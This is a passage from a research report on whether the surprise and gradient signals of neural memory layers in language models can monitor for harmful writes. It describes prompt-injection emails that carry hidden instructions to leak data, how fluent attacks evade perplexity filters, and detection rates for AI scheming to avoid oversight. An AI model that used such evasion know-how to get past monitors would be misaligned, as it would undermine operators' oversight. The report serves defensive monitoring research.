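For Titans, the argument does not change how the signal is computed, but it weakens the case for interpreting it as surprise. A large error may only be a quantity that outer training shaped to help predict text, rather than a sign that the model has met something it failed to remember. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans but did not test this, and the gradient in the designs they did test could hardly be called "surprise" to begin with.

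The gradient-reversal result also doesn't establish that memory is absent, because it measures performance after retraining. Hu shows that, under stated conditions, a dot-product layer trained with reversed gradients can compute exactly the same outputs as a normal one if the signs of the final layer's starting weights and its output are also reversed. Reversing the gradient's sign in a trained TTT-Linear model, without retraining, raised its perplexity from 12.77 to about 2,596.

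With a plain squared error, the sign of the gradient does matter. Hu's small classifier reached 79% accuracy when trained with normal gradients and 70% when trained with reversed ones. Under reversed gradients, each repetition of an item increases the memory's error on it, so the "surprise" a monitor measures would rise as material became more familiar.

Direct evidence on Titans is limited. In their independent reimplementation, Di Nepi and colleagues found that the memory helped when they trained it together with the rest of the model. Removing it lowered accuracy at filling in missing words from 5.5% to 5.2%. On film recommendations, the full model scored 0.44 for how near the top it ranked the correct film, compared with 0.34 for an attention-only version, though an established recommender did slightly better than the full model. But in the frozen-model test described earlier, updating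 the memory alone produced no meaningful learning, and performance slowly declined after the 50th pass.

### Designs that choose what to store

Three recent designs include the selection step that Titans and the delta-rule layers lack, which gives a monitor a clearer place to attach. Their designers wanted better recall or fewer writes, and none tested whether the selected items were harmful.

*AURA* (Chen, 2026) describes a memory for robots that run for long periods without a reset. At each step, the system computes the memory's squared error on the current observation and normalises it by a running mean and spread. A small trained gate network takes the normalised error, the previous memory output and a summary of the observation, and outputs 1 to update the memory or 0 to leave it unchanged. Forgetting happens only as part of an update, and there is no momentum, so forcing the gate to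 0 would block a write completely, without the delayed writing or erasure possible in Titans.

Training penalises AURA's gate when its average write rate exceeds a target, 0.15 by default. The gate can write less often without penalty, and more often if that improves the robot's actions enough. In synthetic recall tasks, AURA matched the accuracy of a memory that wrote at every step while writing 5 to 9 times less often. Random and regularly spaced writing at the same rate succeeded about 37% of the time, compared with 100% for AURA on the same task. With a seven-billion-parameter robot model in simulation, AURA succeeded in 14 of 60 episodes (23.3%) and a system that stored every step succeeded in 13 (21.7%). AURA made a seventh as many writes.

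These results suggest that the gate selects useful observations, but an open gate is not a sign of trouble. At a rate of 15%, a run of 100,000 steps would produce 15,000 writes, too many for a person to review. The gate also does not follow surprise alone, since Chen trained it to improve the robot's actions. An otherwise similar gate trained to predict tokens never opened.

*Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition* (Mouchon, 2026) uses a more literal surprise threshold. The first of its two systems classifies images using a frozen encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers. A small predictor predicts that list from a partly hidden image, and its error is the surprise score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system stores the list as a separate record. A periodic offline phase then trains a simple classifier on the stored records. Because the score comes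 from the predictor and not from the memory's own gradient, this system offers only indirect evidence about Titans. It also needs an additional model. Its advantage is that an operator can delete individual suspect records before the offline phase trains on them.

Mouchon's score detected novelty well, with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.0. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen new item scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Storing only surprising images halved the number of records. The system still classified 84.2% of images from its oldest classes correctly, compared with 83.7% when it stored everything, a difference Mouchon treats as noise.

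The second system gives a vision-language model a novelty score based on similarity to stored concepts. The score separated known from unknown concepts with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's stated confidence. The scale needed calibration first because even unrelated concepts had a raw similarity of about 0.72. Before calibration, a new image scored 0.39 and counted as partly familiar.

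The closest test of an actual write signal is in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (Cui, 2026), which adds a small cache to each layer of a Gated DeltaNet model. The cache stores the exact keys and values of the 64 tokens with the largest *β*‖*e*‖, where *e* is the delta-rule error. When keys have length 1, this product is the size of the correction the token wrote. In a 340-million-parameter model, the cache lowered perplexity from 27.32 to 22.92. On a test that hides one fact in 32,000 tokens of text, the model recalled the fact 58% of the time, compared with 24% when the cache kept the most recent tokens instead and 14% without a cache.

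A smaller experiment compared rules for choosing which tokens to cache by testing whether the model could recall a number from early in a long text. Accuracy was 67% when the cache selected tokens by *β*‖*e*‖, 22% when it selected them by the error alone, and 55% without a cache. The error alone selected many tokens that the write gate *β* had given little weight. This supports reading the gated signal instead of the gradient alone, at least for finding information the model will need later. However, the evidence is thin because the main results come from single training runs.

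A monitor could use the cache as a short list of the largest corrections in each layer, and the cache adds only about 5% to peak memory use. But it fills up even when every token is harmless, so being in the cache doesn't mean a token is harmful. Every token also writes to the main memory, so removing an entry from the cache would not undo its write. Like the gated gradient in Titans, the score does not account for forgetting.

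### Which released models have these layers

By late 2026, some large released models used error-correcting memory layers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi (2026) presents KDA as one of the model's two main architectural changes. Of the 93 layers in its language component, 69 use KDA, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, and its K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 KDA layers. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses KDA. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 attention layers, according to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

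Adoption of linear attention has been uneven. Raschka reports in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that one development team found it handled ordinary prompts well but was inaccurate in reasoning and multi-turn conversations.

Each of these layers computes a delta-rule error that an operator could read, although none is a Titans memory. Each head of a KDA layer in K3 holds a 128-by-128 matrix instead of a growing list of past tokens, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* in the technical newsletter codepointer. A monitor would have to combine at least 69 readings for every token. Moonshot has published the weights and the low-level code for these layers, so outside researchers with enough computing power could test such a monitor. As in Pan and Behrouz's system, blocking a write would leave the text available to the attention layers, and K3 has 24 of them.

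It is unclear whether any released model or service keeps these matrices between sessions. Their fixed size would make them easy to save, but the architecture descriptions cover only how the layers process a sequence. If a service discards the matrices when a conversation ends, the case for monitoring them is much weaker.

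## Does a surprising input tend to be a dangerous one?

A surprise alarm improves safety only if harmful writes tend to surprise the memory more than harmless ones. The evidence comes from detectors that use related signals, such as an image classifier's gradients or a text's improbability. How well these detectors work depends largely on what they compare an input with.

### Four kinds of write

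Surprise and harm are separate properties, so a write can be surprising, harmful, both, or neither. The examples below use an imaginary office assistant whose memory holds several months of company notes.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | The technical manual for a machine the company has just bought | A string of random-looking characters, optimised by an attacker to make the model disclose a password |
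| Familiar | A reminder of the office address | A fluent false instruction: "Refunds no longer need a manager's approval" |

A surprise alarm could catch the attacker's string, but it would probably miss the false instruction. The memory already holds many notes about refunds, managers and approval, so most of the instruction's words would produce small errors. The manual could set off the alarm on many pages.

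Surprise and gradient signals cannot always distinguish false statements from true ones. Suppose two companies run the same model with identical memories, and each memory receives the note "The refund limit is now £5,000". At one company the finance department wrote the note and it is true, while at the other a thief wrote it and it is false. The gradient, the write and the drift are the same in both cases, because the model calculates them from the text and the memory alone. To tell the notes apart, a monitor would need outside information, such as who sent them.

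A surprise alarm can still be useful if harmful writes are surprising more often than harmless ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 writes, of which 20 are harmful, and that 10% of the harmless writes and 12 of the harmful ones are surprising. An alarm that detected surprise perfectly would go off 1,010 times, catching 12 harmful writes and missing 8. About 1.2% of the flagged writes would be harmful, compared with 0.2% of all writes. A reviewer who checked only flagged writes would therefore find harmful ones about six times as often as one who picked writes at random, but the alarm would be far too imprecise to block writes automatically. If only 2 of the 20 harmful writes were surprising, the same proportion as among the harmless ones, the alarm would do no better than picking writes at random.

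### The loss decides what a large gradient means

Unfamiliar inputs can produce smaller gradients than familiar ones, and a well-known detector relies on this. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) introduced GradNorm, which estimates whether an image resembles a classifier's training data. The classifier gives a probability to each category it knows. GradNorm's score is the size of the gradient of a loss that measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, where every category is equally likely. Familiar images scored higher than unfamiliar ones.

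This happens because a classifier tends to be confident about familiar images, and a confident prediction is far from uniform. Suppose there are two categories and the classifier gives them probabilities of 99% and 1%. At the network's output, the gradient is the difference between these probabilities and the target probabilities. With a uniform target of 50% and 50%, the differences are 0.49 and −0.49, and their absolute values add to 0.98. For a less confident prediction of 60% and 40%, the total is 0.2.

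If the target is instead 100% for the category the classifier gives the highest probability, the order reverses. The confident answer now gives a total of 0.02 and the unsure one 0.8. Huang and colleagues tried this version, and familiar images did produce smaller gradients, but the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. The detector performed much worse than the one with the uniform target.

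GradNorm did better than its competitors but was far from reliable. The test used a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and four sets of images from other categories. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, GradNorm also accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 71.0% for the best earlier method. That result used the gradient of the last layer alone, and using the whole network's gradient raised the figure to 69.4%. An operator who has readings from dozens of memory layers may likewise find that some are much more informative than others, and that adding them all together obscures the informative ones.

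The loss in a Titans memory measures error, so an unfamiliar input should usually give a larger gradient. *Forecasting the Past* (2026) reports this pattern in a system that predicts the paths of moving objects. An extra component learns to reconstruct the path an object has already taken, and unusual cases produced larger and more erratic gradients of the reconstruction loss. These gradients are taken with respect to the inputs to the component's last layer, not its weights, so they are closely related to momentary surprise but not the same quantity.

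The choice of loss affects what a monitor can detect, even among losses that measure error. *Mela* (2026), which describes a Titans-type memory, lists several alternatives to squared error, including the Huber loss. This loss behaves like squared error for small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, so its gradient stops growing once the error passes a set limit. If the limit is 1, an error of 2 and an error of 200 in the same output number give the same reading. This can protect the memory from extreme inputs, but it also removes the difference a monitor would use to rank them.

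None of the unfamiliar images in the GradNorm experiments was dangerous. The experiments tested for novelty, so there was no reason to assess whether the images would do any harm.

### Anomalies that are not always errors

Anomaly detection in language models is closer to the safety problem. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer differently depending on a name in the question. The models were to answer correctly if the name belonged to a group that included "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb if it belonged to a group that included "Bob". The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

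The detectors learned what normal processing looks like from easy questions with Alice-like names. They then had to pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with new names. The anomaly was thus a name-triggered switch to a different way of answering, with no attack or dangerous content involved.

Johnston and colleagues list the gradient norm at each attention head among the features they extracted, but report no separate score for it. The closest results are for attribution features, which use gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if an attention head's output were replaced by its average. These features worked about as well as activations (the numbers that pass through the model as it processes a question) on Mistral and slightly worse on Llama. The best attribution detector had an average AUROC of 0.850 on Mistral and 0.730 on Llama, compared with 0.846 and 0.762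 for the best activation detector, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The results behind these averages vary widely by subject. Across all the detectors tried on Llama, the average AUROC was 0.97 for squaring numbers and 0.49 for city populations. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They also found that part of the apparent success in an earlier version of the task probably came from recognising the names. When they replaced the single names "Alice" and "Bob" with 16 names of each type, a detector based on Mistral's activations did the same or worse on all but one subject.

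The standard activation detector for Mistral scored 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer and 0.790 on questions where it gave a wrong one. This is the most useful result for a memory monitor, because detectors that responded to mistakes should have done worse on the first group. The detector detected that the model was working in an unusual way, but it was no better at this when the answer was wrong. A surprise alarm on memory writes could have the same weakness and flag unusual material just as readily when it does no harm.

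### Readable attacks and improbable text

Google DeepMind tested a surprise-like signal against hostile inputs in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The inputs were emails with hidden instructions. When a user asks the model to summarise the inbox, the model reads the attacker's email, which contains an instruction to send private information to the attacker.

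One of the defences was a perplexity filter, which rejects an email if its perplexity exceeds a threshold. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The researchers set the threshold so that the filter would reject 1% of harmless emails.

The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Beam Search produces strings of unrelated words and word fragments, while Actor Critic and TAP produce ordinary sentences. In the last column, the defence is to ask the model itself whether the material contains a hidden instruction. This defence wrongly flagged 2% of harmless emails.

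| Attack method | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Attacks the perplexity filter detected | Attacks the model itself detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search (unreadable) | 99.4% | 68.75% | 100% |
| Actor Critic (readable) | 98.2% | 0% | 100% |
| TAP (readable) | 87.8% | 0% | 98.7% |

The filter caught about two-thirds of the unreadable attacks and none of the readable ones, although the readable ones worked almost as often. The readable attacks had not been adjusted to get past the filter, but escaped because they were written in normal language, which an adaptive attacker could choose on purpose. The last column shows that the readable attacks could be recognised from their content, at least when the attacker did not also try to fool that defence.

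Averaging perplexity over a shorter stretch of text helped the filter catch unreadable strings. When the researchers calculated perplexity in windows of 20 tokens and used the highest value, the filter caught 81% of the Beam Search attacks without rejecting any harmless emails. A short string affects the average of a window more than the average of a whole email. For the same reason, one surprising token stands out more when its surprise is measured separately than when it is averaged over a chunk.

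Shi and colleagues also warn that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and might set off false alarms. They did not measure how often this happens, and their 1% figure applies only to the harmless emails they used to set the threshold. An assistant that reads technical documents would probably need a higher threshold, which would let more attacks through.

These results apply only partly to a neural memory, because perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, while the memory's error measures how poorly it recalls a token that has already arrived. A predictable sentence can therefore produce a large error in a nearly empty memory, as "The capital of France is Paris" did earlier. Unpredictable text can also produce a small error. If a text draws names at random from a list of 20, the best possible perplexity on the names is 20, but a memory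 that has stored all 20 could recall each one with little error if keys and values depend mainly on the name and not on its surroundings.

*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026), a correction to an earlier paper on a surprise-based memory, found that surprise measured by reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text, because the memory must process some text before it can reconstruct anything well. The opening of a document may therefore look suspicious simply because it comes first.

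A memory monitor might flag the readable attacks, which the perplexity filter missed altogether. If the memory holds nothing like the attacker's email, its error could be high. But its error would be just as high for a harmless email on a new subject, so the monitor might also flag a great deal of ordinary new text.

### Where unusual text is a good sign of harm

The best results for treating unusual text as unsafe come from T3, described in *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026). T3 learns from about 40,000 harmless prompts and no harmful ones. Three networks each convert a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. T3 then measures how closely the harmless prompts surround a new text, and treats the text as a threat if it lies too far outside them.

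Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and counted how many harmless ones T3 wrongly flagged. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the more accurate version of T3 flagged between 2% and 19% of the harmless texts. On one of them, OffensEval, it flagged 2.0%, compared with 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. T3 also had a low false-alarm rate, 4.4%, when the harmful texts were dangerous requests disguised as a student's questions. This is encouraging because it shows that a polite, readable attack can still stand out from normal use.

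Other attacks were much harder to separate from harmless prompts. At the same detection rate, the same version of T3 wrongly flagged 17% of harmless prompts on AdvBench, 45% on JailbreakBench and 59% on HarmBench. On XSTest, which contains safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, it wrongly flagged 88%.

The harmful texts in these tests came from each benchmark, but the harmless ones usually came from T3's own collection of prompts. Several of the toxicity benchmarks consist of social-media posts, while the harmless collection consists of requests to an assistant, so a detector could separate the two by style alone. T3 also detected toxic text about equally well in more than 14 languages after learning only from harmless English. It may recognise harm in any language, or treat any foreign text as unusual. Testing it on harmless posts in each language would show which explanation is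 right.

Two of the paper's results help to judge how serious this problem is. On OR-Bench, which tests whether a detector rejects harmless requests that look alarming, one version of T3 flagged 22% of them. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, flagged only 15%, but most of the alternatives flagged more than T3, so T3 isn't simply reacting to style. The second result is from a dataset of paired responses, in which people had preferred one response over the other. Both classes came from the same source, and every method, including T3, performed at about chance level. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the preferred responses, many of which contained toxic language and closely resembled the rejected ones.

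T3 therefore supports the idea that departures from normal use can indicate harm, particularly where permitted use is narrow and well documented. A service that only answers mathematics questions can reasonably treat a request about anything else as suspicious. But T3 compares each text with a fixed collection that people chose as harmless, whereas a neural memory compares it with whatever it has recently stored, which may include an attacker's earlier text. The results are a better argument for adding a frozen reference than for relying on momentary surprise.

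In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of whether novelty helps. They trained their own guard model, a classifier that labels conversations safe or unsafe, and deliberately left seven types of failure out of its training data. They then combined its score with two measures of novelty: perplexity, and the distance between a conversation's activations and those of safe training conversations. They set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms on safe conversations of a familiar kind.

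| Failure left out of training | Guard model alone | Guard model with both novelty measures |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that bypass safety training | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming to avoid oversight | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Lying about a missing or failed tool | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
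| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average | 38.8% | 45.7% |

Novelty raised the average detection rate by about 7 percentage points, with the largest gain on attacks that bypass safety training. It made almost no difference to detecting deception about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that only a few tokens in such a conversation are unusual, so perplexity averaged over the whole conversation barely changes. One false sentence in a long, ordinary chunk could be equally hard to detect from a chunk-level write signal.

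The researchers also tested harmless novelty by translating safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, while the version with both novelty measures flagged 97.8%, a higher rate than for any of the seven types of failure. Most of these alarms came from the activation distance, since the guard model with only perplexity added flagged 10.9%.

These false alarms can be easy to fix once someone notices them. When Feng and colleagues added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used for the activation distance, the guard model with that measure flagged 7.6% of the Swahili set instead of 98.4%, and its average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. A neural memory might make a similar adjustment by itself after processing enough Swahili. However, Feng and colleagues knew the added conversations were harmless, while a memory would also adapt to an attacker's text if it arrived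 often enough.

### An experiment that would settle the question

All this evidence is indirect, because it concerns signals that only resemble a memory's surprise. A direct test would need a model with a neural memory, a set of writes that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and a way to distinguish harm from novelty. The small Titans-style memory that Pan and Behrouz added to a one-billion-parameter Llama model would be enough for a first attempt.

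The test items should come in pairs matched on source, language, length and position in the session, with one harmful item and one harmless item in each. One pair could be an instruction to forward invoices to an outside address and an instruction to forward them to the accounts department. Another could be a false claim that overwrites a correct fact in memory and an accurate correction of an outdated one. The second pair is especially important because both items contradict what is in memory, so both should register as surprising.

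Each type of pair should appear in a familiar version, where the memory has already read several notes on the same subject in similar wording, and a new version, where it has read none. The researchers should control novelty through these earlier notes and check it with a separate model that has no neural memory. They should not match the pairs on the memory's surprise, because that would force the harmful and harmless items to have equal readings and decide the result in advance. To allow for the effect of position, the memory should read the same introductory text before every item.

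The labels need to be checked, since a harmful sentence may leave no trace in the memory. After each write, the researchers would remove the original text from the model's context and ask the model questions that the harmful item was meant to influence. They would then restore the memory to its state before the write and repeat the questions. A harmful item would count as a harmful write only if it made the answers worse.

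For every write, the software would record the gradient norm, the gated gradient, the momentum term, the write size and the cumulative drift. It should also keep the gradients themselves, so that researchers can test detectors that use their direction. Researchers would compare the write signals with perplexity and with a classifier that reads the text. If a write signal did no better than either, its only advantage would be that it takes little compute.

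The main result would be the share of harmful writes each signal flags (its detection rate) at thresholds that flag 1% and 5% of harmless writes. Estimating such low rates takes a lot of harmless data. With 2,000 harmless writes, an observed false positive rate of 1% is only 20 false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. The researchers should report detection rates separately for familiar material, for new material, and for an unmatched mixture in which most harmful items are new and most harmless ones are familiar.

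If a signal does well on the unmatched mixture but flags harmful and harmless items equally often within each level of novelty, it measures only novelty. An operator could still use it where new material is rare or usually hostile. If the signal also separates harmful from harmless items in the matched pairs, outer training has given the memory some sensitivity to harm that its loss function does not explicitly reward. The familiar items would show whether the signal can detect a fluent false instruction at all. A final run on several thousand ordinary sessions would show how many alarms to expect in a normal day, which the matched pairs cannot show because half of their items are harmful by design.

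## Can a memory's own errors reveal that it is being changed for the worse?

Even if a write signal could distinguish harmful writes from harmless ones when they first arrive, the signal would fade as the memory learned. The monitor measures the same error that drives the update, and successful updates shrink that error for any repeated input. Once the memory has learned an input well, the error is zero whether the input is true or false.

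The readings can even indicate the opposite of what is happening. Suppose a matrix memory holds the value (3, 4) under some key, and an operator saves a frozen copy as a reference. The live memory then learns the opposite value, (−3, −4), under the same key. The table gives the distance between the incoming value and the value each memory returns.

| What arrives | Error in the live memory | Error in the frozen reference |
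|---|---|---|
| The new value, for the first time | 10 | 10 |
| The new value, after the live memory has learned it | 0 | 10 |
| The original value, after the live memory has learned the new one | 10 | 0 |

If the new value is false, the last row is an attempt to correct it. An alarm on the live memory's error would go off for the correction but not when the falsehood was repeated. The frozen reference still shows that the falsehood differs from what the memory used to hold. But the numbers would be the same whichever value was true, so the reference shows only that something changed.

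### A monitor that reads the learner's errors

*The Premise Is the Problem* (October 2026) is the fullest test of a monitor that uses the same errors as a learner. Three pretrained forecasting models each predicted the next 96 values in five public data series, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. The models stayed frozen while a small adapter learned to correct their forecasts as the real values came in.

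For each of the 96 positions in a forecast, the adapter keeps a slope and an intercept. They start at 1 and 0, which leaves the forecast unchanged. If the frozen model predicts 20 and the adapter has learned a slope of 1.1 and an intercept of −1, the corrected forecast is 21. The adapter is a Kalman filter, a standard method that also tracks how uncertain each correction is and takes larger steps when the uncertainty is high. Like a neural memory, it changes during use in response to errors.

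The monitor turned the same errors into one score per forecast. It squared the 96 errors, divided each square by the size the filter predicted, and added up the results. It compared the score with the previous 250 to get a p-value, which is roughly the share of those scores that were at least as high, so a score above nearly all of them has a p-value close to 0.

To combine the p-values over time, the monitor kept a running score that started at 1, rose with small p-values and fell with large ones. One rule for updating the score multiplies it by ½ divided by the square root of the p-value, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, 0.25 leaves it unchanged and 0.81 cuts it to 56% of its previous value. Two p-values of 0.01 in a row would take the score from 1 to 25. The monitor averaged 19 such rules and raised an alarm when the average reached 20.

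If every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at each step, whatever came before, the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20, however long the monitor runs. This suits a system that may run for months, because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. A threshold that gives a false alarm on 1% of harmless readings will give about 100 false alarms in 10,000 such readings.

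The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means every ordering of the scores is equally likely. Cards from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable, but daily temperatures are not, because warm days tend to follow warm days.

### Why the alarm went off on clean data

The researchers first ran the system on uncorrupted data, and each of the 135 runs raised between 18 and 1,340 alarms. This monitor had no proven guarantee against false alarms, because it compared each score with only the last 250 and restarted its stake after every alarm. The researchers therefore replayed saved scores through the textbook version of the method. The stake reached 20 in all 180 runs. If the scores had been exchangeable, it would have reached 20 in at most 9 runs on average. The researchers also rechecked 90 runs with the threshold raised from 20 to one million, and all 90 still raised an alarm.

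A simulation isolated one cause, the overlap between the real values used to score neighbouring forecasts. A 96-step forecast issued now and another issued one step later share 95 of their 96 values, so one unusually large error can raise 96 scores in a row. In the simulation, the scorer had the correct forecast from the start and did not learn, and the researchers changed only whether neighbouring forecasts shared values. The stake reached 20 in 2 or 3 of 60 runs without sharing and in 58 or 59 with it, depending on how the software broke ties. When the adapter was also learning, sharing raised the count from 1 or 2 to 54 or 55.

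The guarantee can fail even without learning, since the frozen models' errors on the real data also set off the textbook alarm, in all 45 runs with a fixed error scale and in 39 of 45 with a scale based on recent errors. But learning can also cause false alarms. In a different simulation, the average score rose from 90 to 96 while the filter was still refining its estimate of the normal error size. This small rise set off an alarm in all 60 runs, because each new score tended to be higher than most of those before it. The alarms disappeared when the filter had at least 2,000 steps to settle before monitoring began.

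A Titans memory usually reads text in separate chunks, so its gradient norms would not overlap as directly as the forecasts did. Readings of the momentum term and the write size would overlap, because one large gradient raises several consecutive readings of both. Averaging surprise over a sliding 64-token window would create the same problem, since neighbouring averages share 63 tokens. Even without overlap, ordinary text is not exchangeable, because a document on a new subject produces a run of large errors.

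One remedy is to use only scores that don't overlap. When the researchers kept every 96th score from the real data, the textbook alarm went off in 3–4% of the resulting sequences, compared with 63–67% of sequences with the same number of consecutive scores. In the live system, alarms went off in 10 or 11 of 45 clean runs instead of all 45. But most of that improvement came from checking 96 times less often. Alarms per score fell by only 42% in one feedback setting and 17% in the other.

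An alarm with few false alarms may still be unable to detect a real problem, so its false alarm rate is not enough to judge it by. The researchers tried a betting rule that gains only from extremely small p-values, and it reached the threshold in only 5 of 90 clean runs, close to the expected number. But by 60% of the way through a run, it had lost so much of its stake that 960 steps of the most extreme possible scores could not have raised it to the threshold.

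### A lasting change that the adapter absorbed

In another test, the researchers introduced a lasting change partway through each series. The adapter adjusted to the change within one forecast horizon (96 steps), and its errors returned to normal. The frozen model's scores stayed at 14 to 17 times their earlier level for 2,000 steps.

The researchers then applied a sequential alarm for detecting such changes, with a high threshold, to both sets of errors. Within 960 steps, it detected the change in 28 of 45 runs using the frozen model's errors and in none using the adapter's. It raised no alarms on the frozen model's errors in the matching clean runs. Over all the remaining data, a version that used every 96th score detected the change in 43 of 45 runs, with a median delay between 400 and 500 steps, but it also raised alarms in 8 of 45 clean runs.

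This is the strongest experimental support for a frozen reference. However, the frozen model's errors are still dependent, so the alarm has no valid guarantee. Pausing the adapter after an alarm protected against corrupted data but also slowed learning from real changes.

### Responses that did damage

The main alarm was meant to signal that conditions had changed, so when it went off, the system made the adapter learn more readily. It multiplied the filter's uncertainty by four, which the paper calls a soft reset, and adjusted two other learning settings for 50 steps. With two of the three forecasting models, a brief disturbance in the clean weather data then caused runaway errors in every run. With the third, the final error was between 2.57 and 3.06, compared with 0.36 for an adapter with no alarm.

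The soft reset alone was enough to reproduce the runaway errors. Across all data series and types of corruption, removing it cut the runs with runaway errors from 60 to 1 out of 450. The 60 failures occurred in a diagnostic setting where the adapter received the real values immediately, which is impossible in practice. With a realistic delay, the full system failed in only 2 of 450 runs, but it was the least accurate of the four main versions on the clean weather data.

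The researchers also tested a simple cutoff that shrank large errors before the update and skipped the update when an error was extreme. This cutoff is close to blocking surprising memory writes. In theory it would affect 0.1% of clean steps, but in the median run it affected 34%.

The cutoff worked well against isolated corrupted values. When 5% of the values had large random errors, an unprotected adapter's final error was about 4 to 5 times its clean level on three of the five series, while the cutoff kept it within 5% of the clean level on all five. But when the feedback stuck at one value for a continuous stretch, the cutoff made the adapter much less accurate on one series, where its error was about 15 times its clean level with the cutoff and only 1.3 times without it. The problem in the last row of the table above may explain this. Once the adapter had learned the stuck value, the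 correct values would have looked extreme, and the cutoff would have kept them out. A memory monitor that blocks surprising writes could likewise prevent a false memory from being corrected.

These results all come from forecasting, mostly with one type of adapter, and none involve a language model. The adapter was also of doubtful value, since it was less accurate than the frozen model in 29 of 30 comparisons with realistic feedback. A better correction method from other researchers also set off the textbook alarm in all 45 clean runs, so the false alarms were not limited to a weak adapter.

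The two systems also get different feedback. The forecasting system eventually receives the real temperature or traffic count, whereas a Titans memory takes its target value from the same text it is storing. If that text is false, the memory's error is measured against a false target, and no outside data arrives later to raise the error again.

### An alarm for updated models without labels

Some monitors don't need later feedback. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes one for image classifiers that keep updating on new, unlabeled images. The monitor estimates whether the classifier's error rate has risen too far above its original level.

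The estimate uses the classifier's uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its top answer. Suppose the original classifier was wrong 10% of the time and the operator tolerates 5 percentage points more, so the limit is 15%. On labelled images from the original source, 12% of its answers were uncertain but correct. If 30% of its answers to new images are uncertain, and no more than 12% of all answers are again uncertain but correct, then at least 18% must be wrong. This exceeds the limit, so the monitor raises an alarm once it has enough images to rule out chance.

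The method mainly assumes that the new images are independent of one another and that uncertain but correct answers don't become more common, unless enough confident mistakes offset the increase. An operator can't check the second assumption without labels for the new images. Schirmer and colleagues had labels in their experiments and found that it held in nearly all cases after a short warm-up. If the assumptions hold, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 20% with the settings they used.

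The threshold for "uncertain" has to change with the model. TENT, a common updating method, trains the classifier to be more confident, so uncertainty falls over time even when accuracy doesn't improve. A fixed threshold would gradually stop catching mistakes. After each update, the monitor runs the new classifier on 1,000 labelled images from the original source and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

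With this recalibration, the alarm stayed silent on ordinary images for every updating method in the main tests. On heavily corrupted images it went off within 25 steps. It also stayed silent on satellite images where the error rate rose but remained within the limit. An alarm based on the raw uncertainty instead of the error rate was much less reliable. It went off falsely for one updating method and missed every harmful change in a set of school portraits.

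The alarm also detected a collapsed model. Schirmer and colleagues set TENT's step size too high, and the classifier soon gave the same answer for every image. The labelled images probably helped the monitor, which relies on the classifier's own confidence and might otherwise miss a collapse. Once the collapsed classifier gets nearly all the labelled images wrong, almost every answer counts as uncertain under the recalibrated threshold, which raises the estimated error rate.

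The right signal depended on how the model was updated. For methods that change only the last layer, uncertainty became almost the same for every image and the alarm missed a severe change. The distance from an image to the nearest stored example of a class worked better. A popular measure of novelty gave weaker estimates than uncertainty for every updating method. The researchers explain that it separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, while the monitor has to separate right answers from wrong ones. Surprise in a neural memory has the same weakness, because it also measures how unfamiliar an input is.

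Detection can also be slow, because the monitor tracks the average error rate since it started. After a long period with few errors, a recent rise changes that average only gradually. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't pass 15% until about 3,330 steps later. Any allowance for chance would lengthen the delay.

The two studies agree that a method's guarantee depends on its assumptions, and that learning can change the scale of the numbers a monitor uses. They seem to disagree about whether the learner's own outputs are enough, because the learners failed in different ways. One alarm caught a collapsed classifier that had become bad at its original task, which the labelled images exposed. The other missed a lasting change in all 45 runs because the forecasting adapter had fitted the new data well, so its current errors contained nothing to detect.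 A memory that has absorbed a falsehood is more like the forecasting adapter, unless someone tests it with questions whose answers are known. Conversations and documents also violate the independence assumption, so the 20% limit on false alarms would not carry over to a neural memory.

### Do thresholds on write signals go stale?

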